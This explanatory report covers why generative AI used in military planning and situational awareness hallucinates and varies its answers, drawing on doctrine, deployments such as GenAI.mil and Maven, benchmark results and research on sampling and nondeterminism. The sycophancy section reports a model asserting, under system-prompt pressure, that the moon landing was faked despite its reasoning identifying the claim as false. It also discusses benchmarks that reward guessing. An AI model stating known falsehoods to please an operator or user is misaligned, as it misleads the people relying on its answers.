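# Hallucination and unpredictable output in generative AI used for military planning and situational awareness

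## What is generative AI used for in military headquarters, and what counts as a failure?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or other media on request. The important kind for staff work in a military headquarters is the large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, which lets it answer questions and write documents. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok all run on LLMs. Armed forces use them to summarise intelligence, draft plans and describe what is happening in a theatre of operations. An LLM can produce a hallucination, which is fluent output that is false or that its sources do not support. It can also give different answers when a question is repeated or reworded, which is output variation. A mistake is usually harder to correct in a headquarters than in an ordinary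 office, because people may have acted on the resulting orders before anyone finds it.

An LLM handles text in pieces, each a word or part of a word. The user types a request (the prompt), and the surrounding software often adds instructions and documents to it. The model uses all of this text to compute a probability for every piece that could come next. The software picks one and appends it, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. This procedure doesn't include looking anything up, but developers can have the software fetch relevant documents and instruct the model to answer from them, which is called retrieval grounding. They can also let the model take several actions in a row, such as searching a file store and filling in a form with what it finds. A tool that does this is usually called an agent.

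### How a staff makes a plan

The US Army plans using a seven-step procedure called the military decision-making process, set out in its field manual FM 5-0. For example, a brigade, a formation of several thousand soldiers, might receive an order to seize a river crossing within two days.

1. Receipt of mission: the staff collects the order, maps and running estimates, and works out how much time it has.
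2. Mission analysis: it studies the task, the enemy, the terrain and its own forces, and separates facts from assumptions.
3. Course of action development: it drafts several candidate plans, or courses of action (COAs). One might cross by a northern ford, another by a bridge to the south.
4. Course of action analysis: it wargames each COA, move by move, with an officer playing the enemy, and notes where the plan breaks.
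5. Course of action comparison: it weighs the COAs against criteria that it fixed beforehand, such as speed or risk to the force.
6. Course of action approval: the commander chooses one, changes one or sends the staff back to work.
7. Orders production, dissemination and transition: the staff writes the order, sends it out and hands over to the people who will run the operation.

In the third step the staff screens its drafts. A COA has to be:

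- feasible: the unit can accomplish the mission with the time, space and resources it has;
- acceptable: the likely gain justifies the cost and the risk;
- suitable: the plan accomplishes the mission and stays within the commander's intent and guidance;
- distinguishable: it differs significantly from the other COAs, for instance in its scheme of manoeuvre or its use of the reserve;
- complete: it covers the whole operation, including the supporting and supply tasks, and shows how these lead to success.

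These are pass-or-fail tests, and the criteria in the fifth step then rank the plans that pass. The tests also require different kinds of knowledge. Feasibility depends largely on arithmetic with distances, fuel and hours. Acceptability and suitability depend on what a particular commander wants and will risk, some of which may not be written down anywhere. Three COAs that differ only in their wording fail the fourth test even if each would work.

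The "validity" score in trials of machine-made courses of action (COAs) measures whether a unit could carry out the plan with the stated forces, time, weather and rules, which is closest to feasibility. Each trial defines and scores validity differently, so a commander may still reject a COA that was scored as valid.

An LLM is attractive here because it is fast. Under Army doctrine, a headquarters should use no more than a third of the available time for its own planning and leave the rest to subordinate units, which gives the brigade staff in the example about sixteen hours. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025), a major in the Italian Army, argues that AI can speed up this work, generate more COAs and reduce the staff's mental load. Gallitelli also warns against relying on numbers and algorithmic output in military decisions, where so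 much depends on morale, chance and the enemy's reactions. The staff must still screen an extra COA from a machine as they would one from an officer, which uses some of the sixteen hours.

### Situational awareness

Before a staff can plan, it needs to know what is going on. The standard account of this knowledge comes from Mica Endsley, an engineer who later became chief scientist of the US Air Force. Her 1995 paper *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* divides it into three levels, which for the brigade at the river would look like this:

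- Perception, or noticing what is present: a drone operator sees twelve heavy trucks on a road east of the river.
- Comprehension, or understanding what it means: an intelligence officer recognises the loads as bridging equipment and concludes that the enemy is preparing to cross.
- Projection, or anticipating what will happen next: the staff estimates that the enemy could be across by midnight, before the brigade arrives.

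A mistake at one level carries upward. If the operator takes the trucks for fuel tankers, the estimate about midnight never comes up.

LLMs are mostly used at the second level, because they are good at reading many reports and explaining what they mean together. They also affect the first level when a summary replaces the original messages, because the officer perceives only what the summary contains. An officer who asks a model what the enemy will probably do next is using it at the third level. But in Endsley's account, awareness is something a person has, so even a correct summary adds nothing to it until somebody has read and understood it.

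### Tools in service

The US military has the largest generative AI deployments on public record. They consist of a general chatbot portal for the whole workforce and language models inside an operational system.

The portal is GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon opened in December 2025 with a government version of Gemini. On 31 August 2026, the department announced the addition of ChatGPT and Grok (Fortune, 2026). The portal runs on a network for controlled but unclassified information, and much of its use is office work. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that early users praised it for tasks including memos, slides and award packages, but that officials doubted the accuracy of the results.

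The number of users has grown quickly, though the counts do not quite agree. DefenseScoop (2026) reported 1.5 million users in June, compared with 80,000 people in the department who used AI tools in December. On 22 September, James Mazol, the deputy undersecretary of defense for research and engineering, put the total at 1.7 million of about 3 million personnel, with roughly half a million using generative AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributed its figure to a top defence official. The users in one week cannot outnumber everyone who has ever used the platform, so the two figures conflict. Mazol's total may have been out of date, since Fortune had printed the same number three weeks earlier.

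These figures don't show how much of the use is operational, but some of it comes close. According to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, a Pentagon task force that builds tools on GenAI.mil and other platforms made an agent for spot reports, the short messages that tell a headquarters about an event on the ground. Officials guarding the football World Cup used it, and the task force's lead said it cut reporting from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. He gave no error rate. Mazol also said the department will extend such models to its secret and top-secret networks, where staffs keep operational plans.

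One official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that subordinates may no longer bring in a product they have not run through AI at least once. Under a rule like that, readers further up the chain have to assume that AI was used on every document from that office, whether or not it is marked as AI-assisted.

The operational system is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir develops for the Pentagon. It combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps in one interface. Users identify targets, weigh response options and track outcomes there, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*. Mazol said the system had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's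 Maven AI as a core military system* reported a much lower count in the spring, just over 20,000 active users, which may include only people who use the system regularly.

Maven is now used for routine reporting as well as targeting. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reports that an agreement of 1 October 2026 opens the system to every Marine Corps command, and that the Marines have replaced their manual process for situation reports with a Maven application. Officials say the system handles about 6 million pages of text a day. That figure covers all of Maven's text processing, some of which may not involve an LLM.

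Most of what is known about how Maven uses language models comes from people who spoke to the BBC, several of them anonymously. According to their account, relayed in TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, data from the system went to Claude and other LLMs, which helped identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors. Shyam Sankar, technology chief of Palantir, the vendor, makes a larger claim about the whole process, but only about its speed. He says in Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* that planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take fifty people two weeks and now takes one person four hours.

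The models in use changed during 2026. Anthropic would not lift its limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and in February the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk and set a six-month deadline for removing its tools. On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that all Maven work had moved to other models "months ago", as Vincent reports. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* cites BBC sources who said the military was still using Claude for analysis, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran about a week before the article appeared in October. The department had stopped by the time it appeared, as a spokesperson confirmed in MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Sankar names the replacements as models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models,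 whose parameters anyone can download, such as Nvidia's Nemotron. An outsider therefore often cannot tell which model produced a given document in 2026, and testing one model does not establish how its successor will behave.

The clearest case outside the United States is NATO, which acquired a version of Maven in March 2025, as Tom's Hardware and Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026) report. The alliance bought it for Allied Command Operations, which plans and runs its military operations. NATO's announcement listed LLMs among the system's components.

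### Trials and prototypes

Tools that draft whole plans are mostly at an earlier stage. The best known is Thunderforge, a system meant to help theatre-level staffs draft plans and test them in simulation. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for bringing in commercial technology, gave Scale AI a prototype contract for it. Microsoft was to provide access to language models, and Anduril, an arms company, its Lattice software. The first intended users were the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and for Europe. The contract is evidence that the Pentagon wants such a tool, but not that any staff has planned a real operation with one.

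COA-GPT, Gallitelli's main case, is also experimental, and the US Air Force has run trials in which software and human planners produced courses of action for the same problems. These experiments are valuable evidence because, unlike day-to-day use of GenAI.mil, they have a known task and someone who scores the answers. They are less realistic, however, because participants know that nobody will carry out the plan, and the designers have usually put all the necessary information into the problem.

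NATO also has a research group, IST-207, that assesses military uses of LLMs. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (Johansson and Riihonen, 2025) describes the group's work and adds a small study, in which the two researchers questioned Microsoft's Copilot about possible military uses and tried some of them out. Copilot did well at summarising a handbook and a mission report. Johansson and Riihonen conclude that LLMs are most directly ready for summarising and drafting, which is mostly what the Pentagon's users have done with them since. Their Copilot ran on GPT-4 Turbo, which is several generations behind the models of 2026, so its particular successes and mistakes are a poor guide to how newer models perform.

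### Seven kinds of failure

"The AI was wrong" can mean quite different things. The following list separates them, with hypothetical examples from the brigade at the river.

- Invented fact: the summary gives the bridge a load limit of 60 tonnes, and no document in the file contains a load limit.
- Unsupported inference: a patrol reports that some trucks have left a village, and the summary states that the enemy is withdrawing.
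- Omission: the summary leaves out the only report of mines on the near bank.
- Lost uncertainty: an analyst wrote "possibly artillery, low confidence", and the summary places artillery in the wood without qualification.
- Stale information: the answer puts the enemy reserve where it stood two days ago, although a newer report has it ten kilometres closer.
- Unworkable plan: the draft COA sends tanks over a bridge at 04:00 that the engineers will finish at 06:00.
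- Output variation: an officer asks twice for the best crossing site, and gets the northern ford the first time and the southern bridge the second.

Not all of these are hallucinations. The term covers factual errors, which conflict with the world, and faithfulness errors, which conflict with the documents in the prompt or add to them. The load limit is a faithfulness error even if the bridge can bear 60 tonnes, because the staff would be relying on luck. The position of the reserve is false even though it agrees with a real report. Stale information can also come from the model's training, which stops at some date. The Copilot that Johansson and Riihonen tested had a cutoff of October 2023, and such a model has no information about anything later unless the prompt includes newer documents.

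Every sentence in a summary may be true even when the summary omits something, so a reviewer who checks it line by line will miss the omission. Only someone who goes back to the original reports will learn about the mines. The unworkable plan may also contain no false statements, since its times and places can each be correct but not work together.

Staffs want their tools to draw conclusions, so an inference counts as a failure when the source documents, taken together, do not support it. Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom, quoted in MeriTalk's article on the Army's tools, describes a hypothetical system that combines maintenance schedules, supply data and deployment plans to forecast which units will have readiness problems in the next 60 days. No single document contains this forecast, which makes it useful but also hard to check, because a reviewer has to redo the reasoning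 instead of looking for the statement in a source.

Output variation is not always a fault. When Johansson and Riihonen repeated a conversation with Copilot on another day, its suggestions of documents to summarise had changed for no apparent reason. Both sets were sensible, and a second set is useful when collecting ideas. Johansson and Riihonen still considered such variation a major concern for military applications. It matters for the crossing site because the brigade can cross in only one place first, and an officer who asks once will never learn that the other answer was equally likely to appear.

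### Errors that come from elsewhere

A model can also work correctly and still repeat an error in its input data. Gallitelli recalls that American units in Vietnam deliberately exaggerated the number of enemy dead to please their superiors. An accurate summary of those reports would have contained false totals, and a better model would not have helped. The same is true when a scout misreads a map or the enemy plants false information. Such errors have to be corrected in collection and reporting.

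Image classifiers, an older kind of AI, label objects in images, and they can mistake a bus for a missile launcher or miss the launcher altogether. Maven began in 2017 as a project to apply machine learning to drone video, and its computer vision still does this work. Tom's Hardware says it draws yellow boxes around potential targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones. Testers can count a classifier's mistakes by comparing its output with images that people have already labelled. An LLM's answer can contain any sentence, so there is no comparable answer key, and somebody has to check each claim against the sources.

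In a system that contains both a classifier and an LLM, the classifier's errors can pass into the LLM's output. If the classifier labels the bus a launcher and the label enters a report as text, an LLM may then write that a launcher stands beside the school. The LLM has summarized the report accurately, but the report is wrong. To find the source of the error, an investigator needs provenance, the record of where each claim came from and how it was processed. Without that record, the investigator can't tell from the final sentence whether the mistake began with the image, the person who filed the report or the LLM.

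## Why do language models state false things with confidence?

An LLM can introduce a false statement even when the image, the report and the officer who filed it were all correct. The causes lie in its training, which has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large collection of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any text plausibly but doesn't yet work as an assistant. In post-training, developers use sample conversations, human ratings and automatically scored tasks to turn the base model into a product such as ChatGPT.

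### Likely text and true text

During pretraining, a language model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text. After each prediction, software adjusts the model's parameters to give a higher probability to the piece that actually came next. The model therefore scores well if it gives high probability to what people wrote, whether or not it was true.

When a fact appears often and consistently in the training text, as the boiling point of water does, the likely continuation is also the correct one. But a model asked for the load limit of a particular bridge may have been trained on thousands of texts about bridges and none about that one. Those texts can still teach it that a number belongs after "the load limit is", and that 60 is more common there than 61, so a number remains the likeliest continuation. The grammar and tone will be right, because they follow patterns found in millions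 of sentences, but the number is a guess. The guess sounds confident because engineering reports rarely express doubt about a load limit.

For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's date of birth and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Random sampling explains why the dates differ, but not why the model gave a date at all. The researchers also asked three models for the title of his doctoral dissertation, and all three invented one. ChatGPT's answer included the right university and a year that was off by one, and such correct or nearly correct details make the invented title easier to believe.

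### Why some errors follow from the training itself

Kalai and three co-authors, two also at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, turn this observation into a mathematical bound. They argue that writing valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. In their recognition task, called Is-It-Valid, the test-taker labels plausible statements as valid or as errors. Half of the statements come from the training text, which they assume is free of errors, and the other half are errors picked at random.

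A language model can take this test without any change, because it already gives every statement a probability. Let |E| be the number of plausible errors and |V| the number of valid statements. The model's label is "valid" if the statement's probability is above 1/|E|, and "error" otherwise. The share of wrong labels is the misclassification rate. For any base model,

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

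where the error rate is the probability that the model writes an error. The last term, δ, is a gap between two shares: how much of the model's own output lies above the threshold, and how much of the training text does.

The bound comes from the two ways of mislabelling a statement. If the model labels an error as valid, that error has a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|, so the model will sometimes write it. If the model labels a valid statement as an error, it has given that statement too little probability. Probabilities add up to one, so when δ is small, the missing probability must fall on other statements below the threshold. The valid statements below the threshold can have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, and the rest falls on errors. The bound has a factor of 2 because valid statements and errors each make up half of the test.

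For example, a person's birthday in a fixed format has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.5%. If the model mislabels 10% of the statements and δ is zero, at least 19.5% of its answers are wrong. If it cannot distinguish right dates from wrong ones at all, the misclassification rate approaches 50% and nearly every answer is wrong.

Pretraining tends to make δ small. If δ were large, scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down would improve the model's training score, and training would normally have found that improvement. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, which is the match between confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it gives an answer 80% probability. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but pretraining pushes models away from that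 kind of caution because the output would look nothing like the training text, which would make δ very large.

### Facts that appear once, or never

The bound is most useful for facts without a pattern. A model can learn spelling rules from examples and apply them to words it has rarely seen, but it cannot work out one stranger's birthday from another's. Kalai and colleagues show that a base model's error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

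A model may well have memorised some of the facts it saw only once, but their share still matters because it estimates how much the model never saw. The method goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the items in a large sample turned up only once, about a fifth of the next items from the same source will be new. The exact theorem subtracts correction terms that depend on the sample size. With δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate in the birthday case is about 18% for 100 million training examples and about 8% for one million.

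Many of the facts in a military headquarters have this character.

- Rare facts: the planning steps in FM 5-0 appear in countless manuals and articles, but the load limit of a country bridge may appear in a single engineering survey.
- Recent facts: Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives June 2026 as the date where their knowledge ends. A system card is the document in which a developer publishes a model's test results. For a staff working in October, the position of the enemy reserve is four months beyond that date.
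- Secret facts: the commander's plan and the agent's report should not be in a commercial model's training text at all.

Recent and secret facts do not appear in the training data at all, so the model can only guess at them unless the prompt contains them. The guess may still be good, because armies organise their brigades by published doctrine, and a model trained on that doctrine can often infer how many battalions a brigade has. This makes guessing harder to spot, since an inferred number looks the same in the answer as one that appeared in the training data.

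Asking a model about its training doesn't establish what it was trained on either. When Johansson and Riihonen asked Copilot about military documents, the reply was that some publicly available ones had been part of its training. That may be true, but Copilot generated the reply by prediction, as it does all its output.

Kalai and colleagues set out several limits to the bound. It applies to base models, whereas a headquarters uses models after post-training, which can change the probabilities a great deal. OpenAI's measurements, reprinted in the paper, show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so after it. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program with a fixed list of questions and answers, a calculator and "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. Such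 a program would be of little use for drafting a plan, but it shows that the bound explains where the tendency to hallucinate comes from and cannot predict how often a finished product will err.

The definition of an error is also crude. A long answer with one false detail counts the same as one that is false throughout, and a misspelt village counts the same as a wrong load limit. The theory does not cover ambiguity. If an officer asks about "the bridge" and the model correctly describes a bridge the officer did not mean, the answer contains no error as Kalai and colleagues define it. Their assumption of error-free training text, however, favours the models, because real training text contains mistakes that models can repeat.

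Language models can also make errors when the question contains all the information they need. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, but the correct answer is 1. Models process text in pieces of several letters, which makes it difficult to count single letters. Military staff can expect similar errors when an answer depends on a calculation rather than a fact.

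### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training should reduce these errors, and Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which it did, for instance with common misconceptions. They argue that some errors persist because of how developers measure progress. They looked at ten popular benchmarks, the standard tests that companies use to compare their models. Nine score each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but under its marking guide "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer with an invented detail.

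A company that picks models by how many questions they answer correctly will pick one that guesses over one that admits it doesn't have the answer. Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both can answer 70 correctly, and a guess on any of the other 30 has a one-in-five chance of being right. The model that answers "I don't know" to those 30 scores 70. The model that guesses gets six more right on average and scores 76, but its other 24 answers are false.

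Kalai and colleagues propose to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and to score as follows: a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score of an answer is

p − (1−p) × t/(1−t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this case, which is a slip; a penalty of 2 belongs to a threshold of two thirds.) At 80% confidence, answering is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so the model should answer. At exactly 75% it is worth nothing, and at 60% it costs 0.6 points. Under this rule the cautious model in the example still scores 70. The guessing model gets 76 points for its right answers and loses 72 for its wrong ones, which leaves 4.

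The threshold can reflect how much harm a mistake would do. A staff might accept t = 0 for a list of ideas but want t = 0.9, where a wrong answer loses 9 points, for the load limit of a bridge that tanks will cross. Kalai and colleagues think it impractical to tie the penalty to real harm, which varies by user and task. They settle for stating some threshold openly, even an arbitrary one, so that a model can adjust to it.

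The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't prove that these tests are why finished models hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues support that claim with an argument about incentives and a survey of benchmarks. They don't train one model under each scoring rule and compare the results. Developers also work on things that no leaderboard measures, and customers who catch a model inventing facts give them another reason to reduce hallucination. Scoring whole answers as right, wrong or "I don't know" also fits staff work badly, as Kalai and colleagues partly concede. A one-page summary may contain forty claims, and the useful response is often to state 38 plainly and mark two as doubtful. A model that declines every hard question passes the work back to the staff, but most officers would rather look up a load limit than receive a false one.

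### Agreeing with the user

A model may state something false even when it would have answered a neutral question correctly. One reason is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user or accept the question's assumptions. An officer who asks "Why is the enemy withdrawing?" assumes that the enemy is withdrawing. Most written answers to "why" questions accept the premise, so the model is more likely to explain the withdrawal than to correct the officer. Post-training can strengthen this tendency, because the model learns to agree if the people who rate its answers prefer the ones that agree with them.

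Anthropic measures how often its models reject a false premise. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to the results for Claude Mythos Preview, that model did so 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had made the test harder than earlier editions, so the failure rate of one in five may not apply to ordinary questions. Staff can lower the risk by asking, without presuming a withdrawal, "Is the enemy withdrawing, and what is the evidence?"

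A model may also state something false when it has the right answer, and changing how factual tests are scored would not necessarily prevent this. A benchmark called MASK first establishes what a model states as true without pressure, then checks whether it will contradict this under pressure from the user or from the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator adds to every conversation. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 did worse on MASK than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. Under instructions in the system prompt, it wrote, for example, that the moon landing was faked, although its intermediate reasoning identified the claim as false and the request as low in harm. In Anthropic's broader audit, with about 4,100 simulated investigations per model, the same model was less sycophantic towards users than its predecessors. A model can thus become more resistant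 to pressure from users even as it yields more to the organisation that configured it. An officer in a headquarters may never see the system prompt, which a vendor or a distant office may have written.

Follow-up questions can change a model's answer, but an officer who doesn't already know the subject cannot tell whether they made the answer more accurate or just made it different. Copilot first gave Johansson and Riihonen a confident account of how LLMs could produce realistic reactions in wargames. After more questions, it answered that LLMs also produce incorrect information and have trouble with complex scenarios. The later answer was better, since other research supports it.

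### How current models score

At least one independent test now penalises wrong answers. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025, two months after the paper by Kalai and colleagues. Models answer hard factual questions without searching or consulting documents. They gain 1 point for a right answer, lose 1 for a wrong answer and score 0 for abstaining, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of t = 0.5. The questions cover business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. The test has no military category, so its results are evidence about general factual recall and cannot show how often a model would be wrong about an enemy brigade.

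The October 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, v1.1, reports three figures for each model. Accuracy is the share of all questions the model answered correctly. The net score is right answers minus wrong ones, on a scale from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate is the share of questions the model answered wrongly, when it could have abstained, among those it did not get right.

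Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly (its accuracy minus its net score). Carbon's net score and 11% hallucination rate imply that it got only about 5% wrong. The table gives approximate shares, calculated the same way, for two results from the test's first version.

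| Model | Version of the test | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | v1, when the model was new | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1, September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1, October 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1, October 2026 | 59% | 5% | 37% |

Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, but when it doesn't, it gives a false answer about two times in three. Carbon mostly abstains or answers only in part in those cases. Which model is better depends on how serious a mistake is. With the 3-point penalty for a false answer that corresponds to t = 0.75, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2. This comparison is a little unfair to Fable 5.1, which might have answered fewer questions if the test had announced the penalty.

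Newer models make fewer errors. On the first version of the test, the best net score rose from 33, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, when Artificial Analysis first listed GPT-5.5, to 44, for GPT-6 Astra, in its later results. Scores from v1.1 aren't exactly comparable with these, because the company removed questions that had become too easy. The most accurate model was GPT-5.5 at the first date and Fable 5.1 at the second. Fable 5.1's share of wrong answers was 13 percentage points lower than GPT-5.5's, with 10 points coming from more right answers and only 3 from more partial answers or abstentions.

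Newer models do not always abstain more often than older ones. On a test of facts in several languages, Mythos Preview answered "Unsure" 55.2% of the time and wrongly 12.1% of the time, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on the public questions of AA-Omniscience. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score of 57 was slightly lower, by less than the margin of error. Artificial Analysis gives a much lower score for Fable 5.1, which has the same parameters, but Anthropic used only the public questions, and Fable 5.1 has extra safeguards that pass some questions to weaker models. Google's latest models show that a developer can get a leading model to guess much less. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on version 1.1 of the test, at 4%. The rate alone is a poor basis for choosing a model,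 because the lowest on the first version was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which is far too small to hold much knowledge.

OpenAI instead tests its models on ChatGPT conversations in which users reported a factual error. It checks whether a new model makes any error there and whether it repeats the reported one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports "substantially fewer factual errors" than with Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but its text gives no rates. OpenAI warns that error rates are much higher on these conversations than in everyday use. When OpenAI used this method on an earlier model, the blogger thezvi argued in *GPT 5.5* that a test made of older models' mistakes should give any new model a small advantage. Another OpenAI test is closer to staff work. It gives the model a task that needs a search while the search tool is broken, and counts the answers that don't mention this.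 At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as Astra.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, do better on problems that can be worked out in steps. DeepSeek-R1, for example, counts the letters in "DEEPSEEK" correctly by spelling the word out. Extra steps cannot supply a fact that was never in the training text, and the AA-Omniscience results are consistent with this. Fable 5.1 reached 68% accuracy at its highest effort setting and 67% at the next one down. On the benchmark's first version, GPT-6 Astra scored 44 at "high" and 43 at "xhigh", where it reasons for longer. For the brigade at the river, a model that reasons for longer may add up the crossing times more reliably, but it is no more likely to give the bridge's correct load limit unless someone puts the engineers' report in the prompt.

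## Why can the same question produce different answers?

Even when the prompt includes the engineers' report with the correct load limit, a model may recommend the northern ford to one officer and the southern bridge to another. This has four possible causes: the software picks each piece of text partly at random, the servers may round their calculations differently from run to run, the officers may have worded the question differently, and the vendor may have changed the model between the two requests. The user sees only that the answers differ. Any of the four could explain why Copilot suggested new documents to Johansson and Riihonen on another day.

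### Random sampling

For every piece of text that could come next, usually called a token, a model computes a raw score. Software then turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i and pᵢ is its probability. The sum runs over the model's whole vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026, *The Token Not Taken*). T is the temperature, a setting that the model's operator can usually change. The lower the temperature, the more the differences between scores affect the probabilities.

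Suppose the model has written "The best crossing site is the" and only two continuations are possible, "northern ford" with a score of 2.0 and "southern bridge" with a score of 1.5. (Each continuation is several tokens, but the arithmetic is the same.) The last column gives the chance that two officers who ask the same question get different answers.

| Temperature | Northern ford | Southern bridge | Two runs differ |
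|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 38% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 27% | 39% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 1% | 1% |

The model's scores are the same in all three rows. Lowering the temperature makes the answer more repeatable, but it adds no evidence for the ford. An officer who asks at T = 0.1 will almost never learn that the bridge was a close second.

The random draw is repeatable in principle, because computers produce random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed gives the same series of numbers. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a fixed seed reproduces an answer only if the model, the full prompt, the settings and the numerical details of the computation also stay the same.

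Temperature can also change what a model typically recommends. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) ran a wargame ten times at each of three temperatures and scored how far each nation escalated. The totals ranged from about 1 to 12 at T = 1.0 and from about 1 to 5 at T = 0.01, and the average fell from 6.37 to 3.33. Ten runs per temperature is a small sample, but the results suggest that whoever sets the temperature may be influencing what the model typically advises, as well as how much its advice varies.

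### Rounding on shared servers

At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips the random draw and always takes the token with the highest score. This should give the same answer every time, but it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains why.

Rounding is part of the reason. A computer stores most numbers with a fixed count of significant digits and drops the rest. With three digits, 1230 + 23.4 comes to 1250 instead of 1253.4. The order of a calculation can therefore affect its result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in the first step. Doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A model's scores come from very long sums, so adding the terms in a different order can change the scores slightly.

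Rounding does not explain why the order of additions would change between two runs. One common explanation is that the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish their parts of a sum in an unpredictable order. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of this explanation, which Thinking Machines Lab quotes and disputes. The lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time.

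The company traces the change to batching. For efficiency, a server processes several users' requests together, and its software splits up the arithmetic differently depending on how many requests are in the batch, which depends on how busy the server is. An officer's request can therefore get slightly different scores when other people send requests at the same time, even though none of their text enters the officer's answer.

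Such a shift matters only when two tokens have nearly equal probabilities. Yuan and colleagues found that in one run "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while in another "have" was slightly ahead, at 46.65% to 46.64%. At temperature zero the model picks the most probable token, so the two runs produce different words.

Thinking Machines Lab gave the Chinese open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

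The fix is to make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With it, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the software ran more slowly. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one.

Two widely used programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, have since added modes of this kind, but they are not yet complete. *Vosti* (2026) reports that both still produced mismatched scores in tests that varied how the server handled a request, such as whether it reused earlier work on the same text. The modes also slow the model down, though a newer method does so less. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the existing modes at 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal time per token, and its own method at 1.04 to 1.17 times. An officer cannot switch on any of these methods,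 because they run on the operator's servers.

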